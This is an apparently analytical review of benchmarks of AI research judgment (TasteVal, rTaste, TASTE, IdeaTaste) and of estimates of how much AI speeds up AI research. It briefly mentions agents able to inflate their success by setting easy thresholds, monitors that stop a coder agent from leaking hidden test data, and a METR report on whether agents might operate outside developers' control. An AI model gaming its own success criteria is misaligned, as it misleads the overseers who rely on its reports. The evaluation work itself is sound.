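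These labels overlap, and the shadow evaluations' co-authors disagree about them. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty reasoning or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. An agent that stops exploring after five hours may lack persistence, or may have wrongly judged that it had found the answer. *TasteVal*, a test by Jaffe and Sherburn, addresses this question more directly by trying to separate research taste from implementation.

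If judgment is the main weakness, replication is closer to original research in one respect than the sceptics suggest, because a replicator also has to notice when a training run has crashed or a result is implausible, as the unchecked code in RECLAIM showed. But a replicator who checks can compare the result with a published number. The agents in the shadow evaluations checked their work often and at length, and still had no reliable way to tell whether an idea was bad or a good idea had been badly tested.

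None of these studies scores many models on both replication and open-ended research and correlates the results, so the closest comparison comes from combining separate studies. By Qwen's figures, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored above 80% on PaperBench Code-Dev, and both failed in the shadow evaluations. This is good evidence that a high score for writing replication code isn't sufficient for answering an open question. It can't show whether better replicators tend to do better research, because that would require some agents to succeed at the research, or at least to fail by measurably different amounts. In pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 produced much worse papers with its reasoning switched off, so research quality does vary with the strength of the model, but nobody measured how well that weaker version replicates.

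## Do models lack the judgment that replication leaves out?

Poor judgment seemed the most likely reason agents failed in the shadow evaluations, but the agents also wrote the code and managed the budget, so other causes were hard to rule out. Other researchers have tried to test judgment by itself. The narrowest test covers choosing the next experiment on a problem someone else has set. Broader tests cover predicting whether an idea will work, choosing which of several experiments is worth the time, and judging another researcher's proposal.

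### Designing experiments for a fixed problem

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste by splitting the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but writes no code. It describes each experiment in words to the Coder, an agent that always runs on Claude Opus 4.8. The Coder implements and runs the experiment, then reports the results. Because every Researcher works with the same Coder, differences in score should come from how the Researchers choose experiments and interpret results. A replication test roughly reverses this setup by fixing the experiments and varying the coder.

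The split works only if the Coder does none of the Researcher's thinking. Jaffe and Sherburn forbid the Coder from filling in important details the Researcher left out, suggesting experiments, or interpreting results. One monitoring model rejects descriptions too vague to carry out, and another checks the Coder's reports for advice and results from the hidden test data.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret to stop developers from training on them, but they have published the instructions for another task that they didn't use. The Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from web pages in nine languages. A small language model then trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well it predicts good-quality text in each language, with every language counting equally. The pool has 1.47 billion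 tokens of Mandarin but only about 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher therefore has to work out how much of the selection to give each language, how often to repeat the Zulu pages and which pages are too poor to include.

Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. After an experiment, the Researcher sees a score on practice data, but the final result comes from test data it never sees.

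For comparison, 24 human experts took the Researcher's place, with the same Coder and budget. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

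The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's computing hours to reach a score / model's computing hours to reach the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. Two attempts rarely end on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of whichever did worse. They treat the weaker attempt as having used all 40 hours, and the stronger one as having used only the hours it took to reach that score. If an expert passes the model's final score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25x.

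Jaffe and Sherburn also report the quality of the final result, regardless of how long it took. On this scale, a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
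| Expert baseline | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Among these models, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. It typically matched the expert's result in less than half the computing time, but its final results were only 14% better. A multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as good a researcher, because late improvements are hard to find and an attempt can be far ahead on time but only slightly ahead on quality.

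Jaffe and Sherburn's interval also understates the uncertainty in the expert baseline, because it allows for differences between tasks and between a model's attempts but treats the human results as fixed. Each task had an average of three experts, so another group might have been noticeably faster or slower. However, the baseline uses the best attempt, which makes it harder to beat than a typical expert.

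Replication and experimental taste have improved together across generations of models, as a common factor would predict. Between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scores on PaperBench Code-Dev roughly doubled and the compute multiplier rose from 0.07 to 0.59. The order is less consistent among recent models, because Opus 4.8 scored lower than Sol in Qwen's Code-Dev tests but has a higher multiplier. The intervals for those two multipliers overlap widely, so the reversal could easily be chance.

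### Working without a score

Opus 4.8 matched the experts' final results in TasteVal, but the paper it wrote in the shadow evaluation of the TabPFN question received a strong reject. One difference is that in TasteVal the Researcher learns after each experiment how well it is doing, much as a replicator can by checking against the published result.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this help matters by withholding the scoring function, the practice data and the practice scores on four of the tasks. The Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts had worked with the scoring function, so 0.54 probably understates how Opus 5 would compare with experts who also lacked it.

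Both models sensibly built their own tests. Opus 5 often used public datasets that it guessed would resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, but scores on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. Replication tests almost entirely leave out the judgment of what to measure, and the newer model, Opus 5, seems to have shown better judgment here.

Models were also worse than the strongest experts at judging whether a result was more than noise. Those experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

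A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that repeated runs of the same experiment vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that a researcher tries a change that does nothing. The difference between one run with the change and one without it has a standard deviation of

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points

so the change will seem to gain at least 1 point about 24% of the time. A researcher who tries 20 useless changes and keeps every one that seems to gain a point will keep about five of them.

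A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out may not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from their tests, along with the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt, and asked them to predict each score. Using the previous score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. Models have closed about half of that gap.

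### Whether the solutions were new

An agent might do well in TasteVal by combining and adjusting known methods, so Jaffe and Sherburn checked how new the solutions were. They had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes:

- *Tuned* submissions follow an existing recipe and adjust its settings.
- *Composed* submissions combine published components in a way that nobody has published.
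- *Modified* submissions change the structure of at least one borrowed component.
- *Invented* submissions contain at least one structural component that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 was classified as Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 individual experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful tenth of attempts.

Neither the models nor the experts invented anything. Of the human submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. With 24 experts, 8% is about two submissions. Forty hours of computing on a well-defined task may be a poor setting for invention, or the quickest way to a good score may be to adapt something that works. The result shows that models can match experts on such tasks without inventing anything, but not whether they could invent something when no known method was good enough.

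The better models' solutions resemble the experts'. Composed submissions were the most common among attempts with a multiplier of at least 0.5, while weaker attempts mostly tuned a known recipe. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require more original ideas.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

A researcher with a topic but no method has to judge whether an idea will work before spending months on it. The best test of this judgment compared ideas from people with ideas from an AI agent, then had researchers carry them out.

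In an earlier study, reviewers had rated the AI agent's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to find out how the ideas fared in practice. They randomly gave 19 researchers a human idea and 24 an AI idea. Each idea was on a topic the researcher had chosen, and the researchers weren't told its source. The researchers had three months, spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing which ideas came from humans and which from AI.

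The table gives average scores from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

AI ideas scored significantly higher than human ideas on all four measures before the experiments, but lower on all four afterwards. Their overall score fell by almost two points, compared with 0.6 for the human ideas, a statistically significant difference.

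The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It is significant if every review is counted separately, but four or five reviews of the same paper aren't independent. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the final differences was significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their apparent advantage, but not that they were worse than the human ones.

Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed that the methods would work. One wrote that a paper would deserve acceptance if the experiments succeeded, but that it was impossible to predict whether they would. Once reviewers had a finished paper, they could see that a method barely improved on a simpler one, needed too many resources to run, or had not been compared with an obvious alternative.

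Some AI ideas were also impractical. One proposed asking native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, which was a major reason for its high initial score. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer criticised the paper for this change. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, and no human idea did. But removing those six from the analysis didn't change the result, so their impracticality explains only a little of the drop.

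The ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and all concerned new ways of prompting language models, so they are poor evidence about the ideas of a 2026 model or about ideas for changing how a model learns. The finding about human reviewers is likely to hold for longer. Their scores before the experiments mostly correlated only weakly with scores afterwards, so even experts had trouble telling which ideas would work. Any test that grades ideas before anyone tries them has this problem, whether the ideas come from people or models.

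Researchers also disagree about whether ideas or execution hold agents back more. Garikaparthi and colleagues blamed execution for the failures in ResearchGym. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about economics papers written by AI, where the gap with human work was 2.23 standard deviations for the quality of the ideas and 0.90 for execution. Both could be right, because an economics paper may need much less engineering than a new training method, so its quality would depend more on the idea.

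*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models' ideas differently. It gave six models the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and measured how well the proposals matched papers that people in those fields published in 2026. The human standard was how well the 2026 papers matched one another. The proposals reached 18% of that standard for ideas on average, and 26% for the literature they cited.

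How often a model's ideas matched human ones was a poor guide to their quality. Llama 4 Scout, from Meta, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched few, yet its overall rating was 47 out of 100, compared with 49 for the human papers. On average, the reviewers rated the AI proposals 11 points lower overall than the human papers and 20 points lower on expected success. Part of the gap in expected success may be because people had usually tried the ideas in the published papers, while nobody had tried the proposals. The reviewers also guessed correctly that a proposal was AI-written 86% of the time, so the review was not effectively blind. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results provide little evidence about the leading models.

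### Choosing among one's own experiments

Several ideas are less useful to a researcher who can't tell which one to try first. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested this judgment in six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model received seven recent papers on language processing, with their code. For each paper it proposed five small experiments, once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. Before any experiment ran, the model had to set a threshold for success, estimate the probability of reaching it and rank the five experiments by how much they were worth pursuing.

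Separate agents then tried to carry out all of the experiments, including those ranked last. This is an advantage over tests that run only the top-ranked experiment, because we can see what the model would have missed. When run as a single agent, one model refused one of the papers, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

All the graders were AI models. Three of them judged whether each experiment was sound and how valuable its result was, and two of those three also proposed experiments. There was no human comparison. The counts below are therefore AI graders' judgments of AI proposals, and human researchers might well have disagreed.

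| Experiments | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All proposed | 415 | 100% |
| Sound, valuable and new | 194 | 47% |
| Also beyond the paper and non-obvious | 73 | 18% |

An experiment counted as "new" if two AI judges found no close earlier work. That standard is easy to meet when the starting paper is only weeks old. To count in the last row, an experiment also had to build on the paper or open a new direction, and at least two of three AI reviewers had to think that few or none of ten researchers would propose it.

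Most of the proposals were natural next steps. Two thirds built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction. Different models often made the same proposal. One paper argued that its method for generating text faster was correct, and all four of the larger models, working alone and in teams, proposed the same check of that argument first. Checking a paper's claims is close to what a good replicator does, and Kanke concludes that current agents are better at such checks and at obvious next steps than at going beyond a paper. But the models differed a good deal, with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposing about two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way.

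The models were less impressive at choosing between their experiments. A model's first choice was the one the graders valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. This was 3 percentage points better than taking the experiment the model had written down first, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15. There is thus no evidence that ranking the experiments improved on the order in which the model had thought of them, though the interval is too wide to rule out a useful advantage.

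The order in which the model wrote the experiments seems to have influenced its rankings. In 47% of cases, its top choice was the experiment it had written first, which tended to be an obvious one. The graders also preferred obvious experiments and ones that had met their thresholds. If AI graders and AI researchers share such preferences, the 38% may overstate how often a human expert would agree with the model's choice.

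The models' forecasts were better than guessing. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments on the other papers had succeeded. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well, so reading the code and searching the literature apparently did little to improve the forecasts.

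Success in this sense also depended on the threshold the model set. In one case, four groups of agents tested whether a model's own mistakes harm its later output more than random errors of the same size. The AI reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three groups had required a difference of at least 5 percentage points and succeeded, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. An agent could therefore improve its success rate by setting easier thresholds.

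Kanke's models had the information that every experiment would run, whichever one they ranked first. A researcher who can run only one of five has more reason to choose carefully, and the models might also have chosen more carefully under that limit.

### Choosing a direction and judging proposals

Researchers also have to choose a project's next step once they have its first results. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on this choice. The models saw summaries of real projects, each with two possible next steps, one from the project's authors and one from a similar paper. Models often favour an option because of its position, so each pair appeared in both orders, and a model counted as agreeing with the authors only if it chose their step both times. Random answers would agree 25% of the time. The models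 agreed on between 45% and 67.5% of the 80 pairs.

Ten people answered a smaller set of the same questions and chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so random guessing would have scored 50%, and their result isn't directly comparable with the models'.

This test probably doesn't measure taste. A rule that always picked the option more similar to the project description would have agreed with the authors in 80% of the pairs, more often than any of the models did. Applying that rule requires no judgment about which direction is more promising. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct, and they describe their work as an early attempt to find out what models prefer.

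A stricter test has researchers compare complete proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research in *TASTE*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to research questions, most of which were derived from proposals written by people. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each then discussed disagreements with another researcher and could revise their scores.

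At first, when the researchers were in effect asked which of two proposals was better, they agreed with colleagues 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used only scores given after discussion and with strong confidence. For the final test, they also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

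They estimate human performance on those pairs at 77%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they took a score for each from researchers outside the original discussion and checked which proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Most of the others were close to chance.

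With 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. If all 19 models had guessed independently, at least one would have reached 60% roughly 40% of the time. Fable 5's score alone is therefore weak evidence that it can judge proposals. Its improvement with more time to reason is better evidence. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, and rose by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time.

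One source of error may be easy to fix. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, models often favoured whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they had been told not to give this much weight. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs. A model can apparently judge proposals better than its score suggests if the wording of the task distracts it.

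The researchers' preferences may also be mistaken. Nobody carried out the proposals, and Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings of ideas on paper predicted little about how the ideas would turn out. A score of 60% means that Fable 5 often disagreed with experienced researchers when those researchers felt sure, but it doesn't show whether the model or the researchers would have picked the more successful project.

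### Whether anyone has tested the choice of problem

The same model can do well at one kind of judgment and badly at another, so it is too simple to say that models can implement but cannot judge. In TasteVal, the best model designs and interprets experiments more efficiently than the expert baseline, and Opus 5 roughly matches that baseline. In TASTE, however, Opus 5 is close to chance. Claims about whether models have judgment therefore need to specify which kind.

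The difference has two possible explanations. Models may be weaker at wider judgments, perhaps because developers can reward a model for improving a measured score much more easily than for choosing a good project. But the standard of comparison also becomes less reliable as the judgment becomes wider. TasteVal compares decisions with measured results, whereas TASTE compares them with the opinions of people who often disagreed at first, so a model with excellent judgment could score badly on TASTE if those opinions were wrong. TasteVal scores halved without a scoring function, which supports the first explanation because Jaffe and Sherburn still measured the hidden result. However, this evidence comes from four tasks.

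None of these tests measures whether a model picks a problem that proves important. Jaffe and Sherburn choose the problem themselves, and say that TasteVal doesn't measure this part of research taste. Si and colleagues restricted the ideas to seven topics and one kind of method. Kanke's agents had more freedom, but they started from a particular paper. The value of a 45-minute experiment is also not the same as the importance of the problem behind it. Baig and colleagues only asked models to compare existing proposals.

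IdeaTaste comes closest to letting models choose. In one version, the agents knew only their field and could search its literature. Their proposals shared a problem with the 2026 papers more often than an approach, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble deciding how to pursue a problem than knowing what to work on. The evidence for this is mixed, because two human papers are also much more likely to share a problem than an approach, since approaches are more specific. In the field of automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with assigned topics matched 3.4% of the human papers on their problem and 0.4% on their approach, while the 2026 papers matched one another at 19.1% and 4.5%. The model therefore reached about 18% of the human rate for problems and 10% for approaches, which is far behind on both.

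More importantly, a problem isn't worth solving just because many people worked on it in 2026. If Hamming was right that most scientists spend their time on problems they don't expect to matter, the proposals of a model with better judgment than the field would match the field's work less often. Zhong and colleagues tried to allow for this by having reviewers rate the proposals that matched nothing. The reviewers thought these were the least likely to succeed, but they were predicting feasibility and quality from descriptions and hadn't seen what the work led to.

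Citations are an alternative measure, but they have drawbacks. They show which papers other researchers went on to use, but Trehan and Chopra object that citations also reflect how well known the authors and their laboratory are, where a paper appeared and whom the authors know. Citations also take years to accumulate, so a researcher who tests today's models on new papers has to wait. Using old papers avoids the wait, but then the researcher can't easily rule out that the models learned in training which ones became influential.

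Kanke suggests giving agents and human researchers the same budget to divide among experiments they propose, and letting them change their plans after the first results. This would show whether an agent spends money on the right experiments, and would supply the missing human comparison. It wouldn't show whether the problem mattered beyond the test. That would require following projects that models had chosen themselves, and few such projects may exist. Kanke cites METR's early 2026 risk assessment at four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

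## If AI does most of the labor, how much faster does research go?

If people kept choosing the problems and agents took over the implementation, research would go faster, but how much faster depends on what else slows it down. Owen's interviews suggested that some researchers spend half or more of their time implementing and debugging. If the rest of the work can't go faster, it limits the gain no matter how good the agents become.

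### Amdahl's law

Computer designers face the same problem when they speed up one part of a program and leave the rest alone. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave his name to the formula they use:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that improves, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If a 100-day project includes 50 days of implementation and AI makes implementation ten times as fast, those 50 days shrink to 5. The project then takes 55 days, a speed-up of about 1.8x. Even if implementation took no time, the other 50 days of work would remain, so the speed-up can't exceed 2x. If implementation takes 80 of the 100 days, the same AI cuts the project to 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6x, and the limit is 5x.

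| Share of time that AI speeds up (f) | That share goes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 80% | 1.7x | 3.6x | 5x |
| 95% | 1.9x | 6.9x | 20x |

If agents do half of the work ten times as fast, research speeds up 1.8x overall. Making them a hundred times as fast raises that only to just under 2x, but having them do another 30% of the work at the original tenfold speed raises it to 3.6x. Further speed-up therefore depends much more on whether agents can do the remaining tasks, including the judgments that replication tests leave out, than on whether they write code even faster.

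The formula also leaves out the time researchers spend supervising agents. If researchers in the first example spent ten days checking the agents' work, the project would take 65 days and the speed-up would fall from 1.8x to 1.5x.

### What researchers do with the time they save

When f is a share of working hours, the formula assumes that people can spend the hours they save on the remaining tasks, which may not be true in a team with specialised jobs. Suppose five engineers do the implementing and five scientists do everything else. If a project needs 250 person-days of each kind of work, the team finishes in 50 days.

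If AI makes implementation ten times as fast, the engineers have only 25 person-days of work left, but the scientists still need 50 days, so the project doesn't finish any sooner. If the engineers can do the scientists' work equally well, the team of ten shares 275 person-days of work and finishes in 27.5 days, which is the 1.8x speed-up that Amdahl's law predicts. If the engineers are half as productive as the scientists at that work, the team needs 35 days and the speed-up is 1.4x. The most this team can speed up this project is therefore 1.8x, and the speed-up is smaller if few people have good research taste.

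The formula also assumes that researchers do the same work as before, but faster. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), METR distinguishes the gain from AI on people's old tasks, the gain on the new tasks they take up because of AI, and the gain in the value of what they produce. These gains can differ substantially because people do more of the tasks that now take less time.

Faster implementation lets researchers try more ideas. Suppose a researcher spends 50 days testing ten ideas and 50 days on everything else, and each idea has a 5% chance of working. The researcher can expect 0.5 successes. If AI implements ideas ten times as fast, the researcher can test 100 in the same 50 days. If the extra 90 are as promising as the first ten, the researcher can expect five successes, ten times as many as before and far above the 2x limit.

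But researchers usually try their best ideas first. If the extra 90 have only a 0.5% chance each, they add 0.45 successes, and the total of 0.95 is 1.9 times the original. The benefit of automating implementation therefore depends on whether anyone can supply more good ideas. Agents may not help much, since different models in Kanke's test often proposed the same experiment. The example also assumes, optimistically, that the researcher can interpret 100 results in the time that ten used to take.

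### Waiting for experiments

Writing code faster doesn't shorten training runs, and experiments use most of the computing power that AI companies devote to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training runs of its models.

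Suppose a 100-day project consists of 40 days of implementing, 20 days of designing and interpreting experiments, and 40 days of waiting for experiments to finish. The table shows what happens when AI does the implementing ten times as fast, then all the labor ten times as fast, and then also chooses its experiments better. The last column uses the compute multiplier of 2.3 that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved in TasteVal, so the experiments take about 17 days (40/2.3).

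| | Before AI | AI implements | AI does all the labor | AI also chooses experiments better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing | 40 days | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Designing and interpreting | 20 days | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting | 40 days | 40 | 40 | 17 |
| Total | 100 days | 64 | 46 | 23 |
| Speed-up | 1x | 1.6x | 2.2x | 4.3x |

If the experiments stay the same, the speed-up can't exceed 2.5x, even if labor takes no time. Going faster requires more computing power or better choices of experiment. Research taste also becomes more valuable as AI does more of the labor. Before AI, cutting the waiting time to 17 days would have made the project only 1.3 times as fast. Once AI does all the labor, the same cut makes the project twice as fast, because nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting.

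The 2.3 figure comes from tasks with a score to optimize and may not apply to other research. Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that it refers to time saved on the same hardware, not to using fewer processors. Running experiments one after another lets a researcher learn from each before designing the next, whereas extra processors only allow more experiments at once.

This kind of taste seems to be improving quickly. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% interval: 1.7 to 5 months). The gain looks much smaller when judged by the quality of the models' final results. Measured against the experts' results, these have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no similar acceleration.

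Companies can also buy more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. But agents use computing power too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. No one knows how far extra labor can make up for a shortage of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues discuss only one attempt to estimate this, and it was inconclusive.

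OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey of the company's researchers on what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as well as a full team without agents, the agents make each remaining person 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive. The researchers were less willing to give up computing power than staff, as we would expect if computing power is the tighter limit. But the trades were hypothetical, and people may answer such questions carelessly.

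### What the companies' figures measure

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. This figure can't serve as f in Amdahl's law because f is a share of time, not of code.

The speed-up depends heavily on whether AI also does the debugging. As a rough calculation, suppose that coding fills half the week and that debugging takes 70% of coding time, as one of Owen's participants estimated. If Claude writes 80% of the code but people still do all the debugging, it saves at most 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 12%, of the week, for a speed-up of at most 1/0.88, or 1.14x. If Claude also debugs the code it writes, it saves up to 40% of the week, for a speed-up of at most 1.7x.

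Other figures from Anthropic are larger. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Much of that could be code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated Claude made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high.

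Such surveys are hard to interpret. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but METR doubts that the true gain is that large. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the way its questions were framed. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, by contrast, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. Those tools are now out of date, and METR had to redesign its follow-up because wider use of AI affected who took part.

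OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

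This unevenness reduces the overall gain. If three tasks each take a third of a project's time, and AI makes one ten times as fast, makes another twice as fast and doesn't change the third, the average speed-up is 4.3x. But the project goes only 1.9 times as fast, because the third task still takes as long as before.

All of these company figures are self-reported. Anthropic decides what counts as code that Claude wrote, and OpenAI decides what counts as a successful task and how long a person would have needed. Outsiders have had little opportunity to check either.

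### The pace of progress at Anthropic

We can avoid some of these problems by measuring how quickly a company's models improve. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and 1.7x in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5. In September 2026 it did not claim that AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace.

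An outside estimate by METR in November was higher than the Haiku figure because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff, and concludes that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3x to 3x, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, the speedup was 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

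METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Amdahl's law gives that same speed-up, about 1.8x, whether AI does half of the work ten times as fast or makes 90% of it twice as fast (for the second case, 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/2) ≈ 1.8). We can't tell from the speed-up alone which is closer to the truth. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, which seems to fit the second case better.

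In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company. Even if the staff were right, a 12-fold gain on 48% of the work would make the work as a whole only 1.8 times as fast.

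METR's estimate is limited because its index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it could help others go faster, and accepted that leaving it out makes METR's work harder to check. In his statement, included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to know by how much.

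METR may also have understated future progress. It saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### What people still decide

The evidence so far suggests that people still make the decisions that replication tests leave out. The METR assessment that Kanke cites found no evidence that Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Its report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), is mainly about whether the companies' agents might operate outside their developers' control.

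Finding no evidence of such reliance doesn't prove there was none, and much has changed since March. But later accounts support the same conclusion. According to McCandlish, METR's November assessment concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

Another recent test suggests why people are still needed. METR's latest evaluations included tasks that depend on judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a test involves deciding what is worth measuring, which a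 replicator doesn't have to do.

### Whether faster research makes research faster still

Amdahl's law describes a single improvement, but if AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI, which may speed up research again. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps getting faster without more staff or computing power. They argue that fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

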